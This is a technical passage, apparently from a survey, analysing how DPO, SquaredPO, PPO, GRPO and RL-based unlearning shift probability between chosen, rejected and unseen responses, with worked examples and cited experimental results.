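This holds as long as some probability remains for the unseen responses. If the best unseen response scores at least as well as every seen one, the exponent is −1 or lower, and each seen response keeps at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. *C2-DPO* had already shown a similar result for DPO. The assumption is mild because datasets usually contain only two responses per prompt.

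The table compares the two objectives in the example.

| Model | Reward of unseen response | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| RLHF optimum | 2 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.941 |
| Optimum with penalty on seen responses only | 2 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| RLHF optimum | 0 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 0.683 |
| Optimum with penalty on seen responses only | 0 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.863 |

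All four trained models have the same margin and the same DPO loss. The loss therefore cannot guarantee that training keeps the probabilities of unseen responses close to those under the reference model, even though the reference model appears in its formula.

This result describes what the loss permits, but training may reach neither optimum, because gradient descent starts at the reference model and follows the directions that shared parameters allow. Cutting a probability to $1/e$ of its original value also lowers its log-probability by only 1, whereas experiments have found falls in the tens.

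### SquaredPO

The factor $1/e$ comes from the choice of divergence. Pipano and colleagues replace KL with a general penalty $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, where KL corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$. If $f$ is lowest at a point $c \le 1$, the cut is to at most $c$ times the reference probability, and for KL $c$ is $1/e$. They call a divergence displacement-resistant if $f$ is lowest at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to rule out the cut, but not that it is sufficient to prevent displacement.

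A second condition keeps the method usable. The slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, so that the optimum never gives any response zero probability. Only then does a DPO-like loss follow. Their choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, meets both conditions and gives the SquaredPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\, a e^{-a} - \beta\, b e^{-b}\right)$$

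As before, $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the start of training. DPO has $a$ and $b$ in place of $ae^{-a}$ and $be^{-b}$. Pipano and colleagues describe the extra factor, $e^{-a}$ or $e^{-b}$, as a $\beta$ that adapts to each response, growing as the response loses probability and so pulling that probability back up.

Differentiating the loss suggests that stopping early also matters. The two weights are

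$$d_w = \beta s\,(1-a)e^{-a}, \qquad d_l = \beta s\,(1-b)e^{-b}$$

where the shared factor $s$ is $\sigma(\beta b e^{-b} - \beta a e^{-a})$. Both weights are equal at the start, so the first step has the same direction as DPO's. If the chosen response has then fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 3, the ratio of chosen to rejected weight is only 0.07, which favours the chosen response less than DPO's ratio of 1 does. But the shared factor shrinks very quickly. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a fall of 6 in the rejected response alone reduces its weight to less than a millionth of the initial value. DPO's weight would still be at 97%. SquaredPO also limits gains, because $d_w$ turns negative once the chosen response is more than 2.7 times as likely as at the start.

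Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four passes, with both DPO and SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a small Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%, so how often chosen responses keep losing probability under DPO depends heavily on the setup.

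The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the original model. χPO is another variant. Its divergence reaches its minimum at 0.57, which lies between the minimum points for KL and SquaredPO.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

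The order after four passes matches the theory's prediction, and SquaredPO clearly avoided DPO's decline. But with a win rate of 51%, it barely improved on the model it started from. After one pass, it also scored almost the same as DPO on two general benchmarks. These results support SquaredPO as protection against overtraining more than as a way to learn better summaries. Pipano and colleagues did not tune its settings, which may have held it back.

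### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under four conditions: raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data reproduce their choice rates, comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, the model is flexible enough to fit every comparison, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. In the example, adding comparisons between the chosen response and the unseen one would be enough. Raters would prefer the unseen response 73% of the time, which fixes a second ratio. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the chosen response must then end at 0.043. With real text, there are far too many possible responses to link them all this way.

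Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, show another way to get this coverage. They consider losses that fit differences in reward instead of the rewards themselves, which also makes $Z$ cancel. If the pairs come from the current model, these losses have the same target as losses that fit the whole distribution. So fitting differences can settle the level if training also samples the other responses. They also conclude that DPO's target is not the RLHF optimum, which can be true only where at least one of the four conditions fails.

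*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when the model cannot fit every comparison, DPO finds the closest available fit to the raters' choice probabilities, weighting each pair by the number of times it appears. Collecting more labels for one pair can therefore change the model DPO produces, whereas the RLHF objective with a fixed reward function has no such weights.

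Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition, on the reference model. Let $\Delta r$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The margin at the RLHF optimum is

$$M_{\pi^*} = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues state in Theorem 3.5 that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference margin $M_{\text{ref}}$ exceeds $-\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair, which means that the RLHF optimum ranks every pair correctly. If $\Delta r$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −50 fails this condition. Its margin at the optimum is −30, so the rejected response still ranks first.

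The ranking problem is real, but it does not distinguish DPO from RLHF in the way the theorem claims. In the example, raters would pick the chosen response 88% of the time, and with labels in that proportion the DPO loss is also lowest at −30. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whatever the sign of the optimal margin. Their proof that the objectives differ uses only labels that favour the chosen response, for which a larger margin always lowers the loss. With only such labels, DPO has no finite optimum for *any* pair, including those that meet the condition. A dataset that labels each pair once has this form, so DPO and RLHF can differ in practice, but the reference margin is not the cause.

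Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the reward scores. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. If the scores were Bradley–Terry rewards, raters would pick the chosen response 50.5% of the time at that difference. Reference margins varied far more, with a standard deviation of 47, so whether a pair meets the condition depends mostly on whether the reference model already ranks it correctly.

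A poor reference model hurt DPO in their experiments. After they fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.6% for their own method, constrained preference optimization. (Contrastive preference optimization, also called CPO, is an unrelated method.) The constrained method requires a larger margin on each pair, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart for longer, but it still weights the chosen and rejected responses equally. It can therefore correct more rankings, but if a small step on a pair displaces the chosen response under DPO, it would also do so under this method.

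### Which results apply to IPO, SimPO and NPO

Like DPO, IPO does not determine the level of the two probabilities, and the argument about unseen responses also applies to it. With either the full or the partial penalty, the difference in reward between two seen responses at the optimum equals $\beta$ times the growth in their margin. Any loss computed from that difference, logistic or squared, is therefore the same for both objectives. IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the conditions for agreement with RLHF do not apply to it directly. But it can leave a pair in the wrong order for the same reason as DPO, if the reference margin is below $-1/(2\tau)$.

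SimPO also leaves the level open, but the other results do not apply to it. Yang and colleagues point out that SimPO does not come from an RLHF objective, and without a reference model it has no optimum of the form above and no factor of $1/e$. It also avoids their ranking problem, because its target applies to the model's own averages rather than to an improvement over a reference.

NPO's loss contains a single log-probability, that of the text to be forgotten, so minimizing the loss lowers that text's probability but doesn't determine where the probability goes. NPO also can't be derived exactly from the RLHF objective, as DPO can. In DPO, the $\beta \log Z$ term cancels between the chosen and rejected responses. NPO has no chosen response to cancel it, and its loss omits the term anyway.

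### The argument that likelihoods should fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that falling likelihoods are what one should expect from DPO. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any model that differs from its reference must, on average, give lower log-probabilities to the reference model's own responses. In the worked example, the RLHF optimum changes the three log-probabilities by −0.84, −1.84 and +0.16. Weighted by the reference probabilities, the average change is −0.14, even though the most common response became more likely.

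The identity concerns all of the reference model's responses, not the chosen ones in particular. Rafailov and colleagues connect it to the chosen responses through the common practice of fine-tuning on them before DPO. If the reference model has learned to produce responses with the same distribution as the chosen ones, an average over the chosen responses is an average over its own output, so it has to fall. Their experiment with Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR fits this account. When the model was fine-tuned first, both chosen and rejected responses lost likelihood during DPO. Without fine-tuning, the likelihoods showed little overall trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above their starting level.

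The argument is correct but limited. Fine-tuning only approximates the distribution of the chosen responses, and displacement can occur without it. In the single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues, the chosen answer's probability also collapsed in models trained without this step. The identity also does not determine how large the fall should be, and it holds for every change to the model, good or bad.

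So an expected fall in likelihood can still do harm. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled both responses from the model itself, which is close to the situation in which the identity predicts a fall. Training made the model refuse far less often. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that DPO after fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause overfitting.

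## PPO and learning from the model's own samples

PPO, the usual method for optimizing the RLHF objective, lowers the probability of some responses, as DPO does, but it samples them from the model it is training and draws new ones every few updates. There are good theoretical reasons to think this limits displacement, but few studies have measured whether it does.

### One PPO step

In each round of PPO, the current model first answers a batch of prompts. A reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score, which is that answer's contribution to the reference penalty in the RLHF objective.

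A second network, the critic, estimates from the text so far what score the answer will receive. The advantage $\hat A_t$ of token $t$ is roughly the score the answer actually receives minus this estimate.

PPO then makes one or more updates on the batch. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The updates raise the average, over all sampled tokens, of

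$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives the GRPO version, which has the same clipped term but puts the reference penalty in the objective instead of the score. Su and colleagues describe a variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for diverging from the model that produced the samples.

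At the first update every ratio is 1, so each token contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. When the advantage is negative, this term pushes the token's probability down. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists PPO, along with DPO and IPO, among the methods with a negative gradient.

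This negative gradient differs from DPO's because it comes from subtracting an expected score from every reward, which mainly reduces noise and does not change the average update. Equal pushes on a model's own samples cancel on average, as in the calculation for BS-S. If rewards were between 0 and 1 and nothing were subtracted, no sample would get a negative gradient, yet the average first update would be the same.

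### The average update on four tokens

For a single position with independent logits, the average update is

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

The table applies it to the earlier four tokens, with a step size of 1 and no reference penalty. The average reward is 0.57.

| Token | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
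|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.056 | 0.783 |
| B | 0.15 | 1 | +0.43 | +0.065 | 0.166 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.006 | 0.010 |

Token $y$ has by far the worst advantage, but A's logit falls ten times as much because the model samples A eighty times as often. Probability therefore moves from A to B. In the off-policy case, a gradient ascent step of the same size against $y$ instead raised A's probability to 0.890 and cut B's to 0.087.

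The on-policy update is also slower than a DPO-style step on the fixed pair of B over $y$, which raised B to 0.326. Under the on-policy update, $y$ rises slightly instead of falling, from 0.0100 to 0.0103, because the probability A loses goes partly to every token whose own logit hardly moved.

### Rare responses get few pushes

Unlike the push in gradient ascent on a fixed text, the average push with fresh samples shrinks towards zero as a token becomes unlikely, because the model seldom produces it. Suppose the advantage stays at $-a$, and count only the push on the token's own logit. For a small probability $p$, the log-probability then falls at a rate of about $a\,p$, which gives

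$$\frac{1}{p_t} = \frac{1}{p_0} + a\,t$$

At $a = 0.57$, halving a probability of 0.01 takes about 175 steps of size 1, whereas a single step of gradient ascent cut it to a fifth. NPO's weight shrinks much more slowly as the probability falls. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it halves after the log-probability falls by about 11, compared with 0.69 here.

Tajwar and colleagues prove a more general version for independent logits. On-policy reinforcement learning with a reference penalty minimises the KL divergence from the model $p$ to a target distribution $q$, and one step changes the log-probability of a response $x$ by

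$$\eta\, p(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response. The leading $p(x)$ is the sampling frequency, and it slows pushes up as well as pushes down. If a good response has a probability of 0.001, a target of 0.2 and the divergence is 1, this term is about 0.006 for a step size of 1. Supervised training on samples from the target would give 0.199. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* describes the practical consequence for GRPO, where the rarity of correct samples holds back learning on truly hard questions.

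The argument works better for tokens and kinds of answer than for complete responses. Any particular 200-token response is so improbable that the model will almost never write it twice, yet every batch contains such responses, and PPO lowers the probability of many of them. The model gave high probability to most of their tokens, but a long response can easily include a few unlikely ones.

### What clipping stops

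When a token has a negative advantage and its probability ratio drops below $1-\epsilon$, the clipped term becomes constant and its gradient is zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the term stops lowering the token's log-probability once that log-probability has fallen by 0.22 in that round.

This limit is loose because it applies to each token separately. The log-probability of a 200-token response could fall by 45 before clipping had removed the gradient from every token. The ratio also resets to 1 with each new batch, so a token that the model keeps sampling and PPO keeps penalising could fall to 1% of its starting probability in about twenty batches. Clipping cannot restrain the first update on a batch, and updates on other tokens can push a token's probability past the limit after clipping has removed its own gradient.

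Clipping also does not cap the push on a penalised token that has become more likely since the model sampled it. If the token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, its ratio is 20, and the push is 20 times as strong as it would be at a ratio of 1 with the same log-probability gradient.

The push can grow before the limit stops it. The derivative of the ratio with respect to the token's own logit is $\pi(1-\pi)/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ its probability at sampling. For a token that starts at 0.9, this derivative is 0.10 at first and 0.22 when the probability has fallen to the limit of 0.72. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) observed this pattern in PPO training, where gradient norms rose before clipping took effect. The largest spikes came from tokens with probabilities near 0.5, and tokens with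 negative advantages dominated the updates.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when GRPO takes small steps, clipping and the probability ratios leave the average direction of training unchanged to leading order. When clipping does have an effect, its lower limit makes the model's predictions more varied and its upper limit makes them less varied, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The lower limit therefore counteracts the kind of concentration that squeezing produces.

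### New samples show where the probability went

Unlike the DPO loss, PPO also covers responses outside the preference pairs. When a response gains probability, the model samples it more often in the next batch, and the reward model scores it. If a model that should refuse harmful requests began to comply with a fifth of them, about a fifth of its new answers to such requests would be compliant, and a sound reward model would penalise them.

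The reference penalty helps in the same way, because PPO computes it on the current model's answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is 100 times more likely under the current model than under the reference model loses 0.46 from its score.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO and PPO on small networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference data that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO gave them low probability and learned the best response to each prompt. Few other studies compare the two methods' probabilities directly.

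### A correct answer can still lose probability

A good response can still lose probability. Suppose there are three answers with independent logits: two correct ones with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.39. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, an average step of size 1 raises the common correct answer to 0.705 and lowers the wrong one to 0.286, but the rare correct answer also falls, from 0.0100 to 0.0093. In this setting, a DPO step on a single pair could never lower the chosen token's probability. The fall is harmless because the probability moves to another correct answer, but an experimenter who tracked only the rare answer would not see that.

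Shared parameters are a bigger problem, because sampling a wrong answer from the current model does not change how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of a correct answer.

### When the protections fail

The sampling argument assumes that the samples reflect the model's current probabilities. Tajwar and colleagues varied how many samples PPO drew from the model at a time, while keeping the batch size for each update fixed. Larger collections of samples were staler because the model went through more updates before PPO drew new ones. When the reward favored short answers, which the model rarely gave at first, PPO learned more slowly from staler samples. Staleness made little difference when the reward favored the length that the model already tended to produce.

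PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its correction for outdated samples. If a penalised token's probability has fallen from 0.20 at sampling to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.05, and clipping removes that token's gradient. A method without such a correction would keep lowering the probability.

Small batches are a separate problem, because the calculation above describes an average over many samples. Suppose a batch has a single sample, the token $y$ with its advantage of −0.57. The step then raises A from 0.80 to 0.857 and cuts B from 0.15 to 0.111, which is the squeezing effect again. Other samples cancel this effect in a large batch, but may not in a small one.

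Xu and colleagues found that batch size mattered a great deal for PPO. They trained CodeLlama-34B to solve programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests.

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
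| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO made the model much worse. The table doesn't show whether squeezing was responsible, since noisy updates can damage a model in many ways. Large batches helped. This doesn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues' result, because averaging more samples into each update reduces noise, whereas making more updates between rounds of sampling makes the samples stale.

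New samples do not protect the model when the reward model is faulty. In Xu and colleagues' main theoretical example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The DPO loss allows a final model that gives the third response a probability of 0.9, but PPO cannot reach that model because the reference penalty would be infinite. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is finite. If the reference probability of the third response were 0.001 and the reward model wrongly scored it one point above the best response, the RLHF optimum with $\beta$ at 0.1 would give it about 98% probability.

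### What the 2024 comparisons measured

People often cite three works from 2024 as evidence that PPO avoids DPO's problems. These works are now dated, and none of their main results show how the log-probability of a fixed set of chosen responses changed under PPO.

Tajwar and colleagues come closest in method, because they tracked the probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected responses throughout training. They did this only for DPO, IPO and supervised fine-tuning, and for PPO they report rewards and answer lengths. Under DPO, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability in Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm data. In Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. They suggest that the UltraFeedback responses differ more in meaning because they come from models of different ability.

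Xu and colleagues compared the methods mostly by task performance, and PPO did better. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of test problems before preference training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. That looks like collapse, but Xu and colleagues do not show which probabilities changed.

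Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that methods with a reward model avoid the problem. They show that DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability shrinks, whereas a reward model's gradients with respect to the two responses' scores stay equal in size. But probabilities and scores are different quantities, and DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are also equal in size. Their argument covers only how the reward model learns, not how PPO then changes the language model. Their experiments compare PPO and DPO only on task scores, and PPO did better on six of seven measures for writing Chinese poems and slogans.

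The claim that PPO causes less displacement than DPO therefore rests on the mechanism, toy models and better task results. The task results are weak evidence, because a model can do better on a task while particular good responses lose probability.

### DPO on the model's own responses

Developers can also run DPO on fresh samples by having the current model write both responses and a reward model pick the better one. In the four-token example, a step of size 1, averaged over pairs drawn this way, raises B's probability to 0.219, lowers A's to 0.725 and leaves $y$'s at about 0.011. Rare tokens again receive few pushes because they seldom appear in a pair.

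*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives when a response gains probability under such training. To first order, the change in its log-probability is proportional to its actual win rate minus the win rate the current model implies. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons would lose probability if the model implied 90%, so some drops in the probability of good responses correct the model's overestimates.

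In Tajwar and colleagues' tasks where the best answers were initially rare, on-policy DPO learned faster and reached better results than both offline DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues collected new pairs less often, after each full round of training. Starting from a model fine-tuned on safe answers, DPO on fixed pairs produced 71.8% safe answers. One round with the model's own responses raised this to 86.7%, and two rounds raised it to 99.7%, about the same as PPO, though PPO's answers were far more helpful. On CodeContest, DPO solved only 3.2% of problems even with new pairs.

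The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues showed with Llama-3-8B-Instruct that collecting pairs only once, before training, is not enough to prevent likelihood displacement. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

Yan and colleagues' measurements fit this result. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token.

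| Chosen from | Rejected from | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.050 | −0.059 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.158 | −0.073 | +0.051 | −0.306 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | +0.068 | −0.174 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | +0.085 | −0.116 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that the rejected responses lost the least probability when both responses came from Baichuan2-33B, but this was also the only combination in which the chosen responses lost probability. Sampling both responses from one model avoids very unlikely rejected responses but tends to produce similar pairs, whose gradients are more closely aligned.

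The drops were probably harmless, since this combination also gave the best accuracy for both models. For the 33B model, the total log-probability of a 200-token answer fell by only about 0.5. The larger drop in the 13B model is weaker evidence about on-policy training, because that model trained on answers written by the 33B model. The 13B model gave those answers an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model.

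### Training only on wrong answers

A stronger test of sampling is to remove every update that directly raises an answer's probability. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each and updating only to make the wrong ones less likely. Both models improved, whereas unrestrained updates of this kind on off-policy answers are gradient ascent and tend to end in gibberish. Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on the MATH test set with one attempt per problem, level with GRPO's 93.9%.

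The share of correct answers among new training samples also rose. Since the samples come from the current model, this share estimates the *total* probability of all correct answers. It cannot show whether any particular correct answer became more likely.

When Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, the model's predictions stayed almost as varied as before training. Training only on correct answers reduced variety sharply, and PPO fell in between. The difference between the first two methods is puzzling because their objectives, as the paper defines them, are the same apart from a constant. One minimises the total probability of wrong answers, the other maximises that of correct answers, and the two totals add up to one. With unlimited samples and a fresh batch for every update, the two methods would train the model identically. The difference must come from departures from these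 conditions, such as having only eight samples per problem or leaving some samples out of each batch. Results about "negative reinforcement" may therefore change with the sampling set-up.

### Unlearning by reinforcement learning

Unlearning offers another test, because a reward can penalise a model for revealing material it is meant to forget in its own answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Quark, a 2022 method for reducing toxic and repetitive text, as a pioneering example of this approach. It also describes a method that rewards a model for paraphrasing the forget set, which prevents word-for-word copying but doesn't necessarily remove any knowledge.

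Recent unlearning work uses GRPO, which trains on the model's own samples, so it can also penalise a paraphrase that leaks the information, provided the reward recognises it. The reward also determines what should replace the forgotten text, which gradient ascent and NPO don't specify. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) aims for a useful answer about the broader topic where possible, instead of a refusal, and compares several rewards because each may produce different behaviour.

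*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) offers two guarantees. One limits how much the model's average usefulness on retained data can change, and this limit grows with the square root of the model's KL divergence from the original model. At a divergence of 0.02, usefulness could change by at most 10 percentage points. However, GRPO's penalty discourages divergence without capping it, and a small divergence on the training prompts does not ensure a small one on other prompts.

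The other guarantee, which depends heavily on an assumption about the updates, is that the probability of a forbidden token shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If the fraction were 1%, a leak with a probability of 1% would fall to less than one in a million after 1,000 steps. By the sampling argument, with independent logits, a penalty of 1 and steps of size 1, it would still be between 0.05% and 0.09% after the same number of steps. GRPO strengthens the push against rare leaks by rescaling the scores within each group, but it can only penalise a leak that appears in a sampled answer. If a leak has a probability of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain no leak.

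Zhu and colleagues' result makes it plausible that sampling prevents the collapse seen with gradient ascent. However, their models had correct answers to move towards, and a model that must forget a fact may have none. Sampling also makes the last traces of a fact hard to remove, and a user who keeps asking can still find them.

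## Falling probability of correct answers in GRPO

Few studies have tracked the probability of good answers under PPO, but researchers have measured it directly for GRPO. Sampling from the current model does not fully prevent displacement. Some correct answers become less likely after an update that directly trains the model to produce them, and many others become only slightly more likely.

### How GRPO weights correct and wrong answers

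GRPO compares each sampled answer with the others in its group, often eight per question, instead of using PPO's critic. An answer that an automatic checker gives the score $r_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the answer shares this advantage, so GRPO penalises the sound first steps of a wrong answer along with the mistake.

With a score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, GRPO contrasts the correct group with the wrong one, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove in their Lemma 4.2. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, each correct answer has the weight $w^+$ and each wrong one the weight $w^-$:

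$$w^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad w^- = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, $p$ is 0.25. Each correct answer gets an upward push of 1.73, and each wrong one gets a downward push of 0.58. The total upward and downward pushes are equal, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.46.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Push up on each correct answer | Push down on each wrong answer |
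|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.65 |

If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The lemma also describes clipping for whole answers, although GRPO clips each token separately. The two versions have the same gradient at the first update after sampling, when nothing is clipped.

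The general update for preference pairs extends to groups. The log-probability of a correct answer with gradient $g_i$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\left(w^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \langle g_i, g_k \rangle \;-\; w^- \sum_{\text{wrong}} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle\right)$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, all gradients have length 1, and every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.7. For each correct answer, pushing up the correct answers adds 1.73 × 1.7 = 2.94 and pushing down the wrong ones subtracts 0.58 × 6 × 0.7 = 2.42, for a net gain of only 0.52. If the wrong answers' gradients have length 2, the amount subtracted doubles and each correct answer has a net loss of 1.9.

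### What one update does

Deng and colleagues measured this effect in three small models. They used MATH, a set of competition-style problems, for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and past problems from AIME, a harder American contest, for DeepSeek-1.5B. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the question only if some answers were right and some wrong. For each remaining question, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model before the next question, so interference from other questions cannot explain the results.

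In DeepSeek-1.5B, the correct answers to a substantial share of the questions became less likely. In the two Qwen models, the likelihood of the correct answers changed only slightly for many questions.

To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, Deng and colleagues repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. Correct answers then gained much more likelihood overall, and several times as much for many of the questions where they had gained least. But for some questions in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they gained less than under ordinary GRPO, so penalizing wrong answers can also help the correct ones.

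Removing the negative gradient did not produce a better model. After full training on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 19.1% to 41.1% with GRPO and to 39.8% without negative gradients. The 1.3-point difference is small, and about half of it comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. It is still evidence that a bigger rise in the probability of sampled correct answers is not always better.

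### Nearly correct answers do the most damage

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly, left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, and arrived at 8 instead of 9. Another wrong answer had the right result in the wrong format. On a problem about a combination lock, DeepSeek-1.5B reached the correct answer several times but kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit, so the checker marked the response wrong.

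Deng and colleagues explain this with a token-level version of the hidden-state similarity that Razin and colleagues used for DPO. Take a token $a$ in a correct answer and a token $b$ in a wrong one, with hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$ just before them. Penalising $b$ lowers the probability of $a$ in proportion to

$$\langle e_a - \pi_a,\; e_b - \pi_b \rangle \, \langle h_a, h_b \rangle$$

Here $e_a$ is a list with a 1 for token $a$ and a 0 for every other token, and $\pi_a$ lists the model's predicted probabilities at that position. If the product is negative, the penalty raises the probability of $a$.

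Suppose that at some point in both the correct and the wrong answer, the model predicts "9" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.4 and some other token with 0.1. If the correct answer has "9" and the wrong one has "8", the first factor is −0.48, and the penalty helps the correct answer. If both have "9" and the wrong answer goes wrong later, the factor is +0.42, and the penalty hurts the correct answer. For a shared token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, the factor is only about 0.0002, so the harm comes mainly from shared tokens that the model was unsure of.

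Each question's score is the sum of these products over all pairs of tokens, minus the matching sum for the correct answers. The ten highest-scoring questions included five of the ten whose correct answers gained least for DeepSeek-1.5B and six of the ten for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with about two expected by chance. This test matters more than the proof because the theory assumes that training can move every hidden state freely.

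### Penalising fewer tokens

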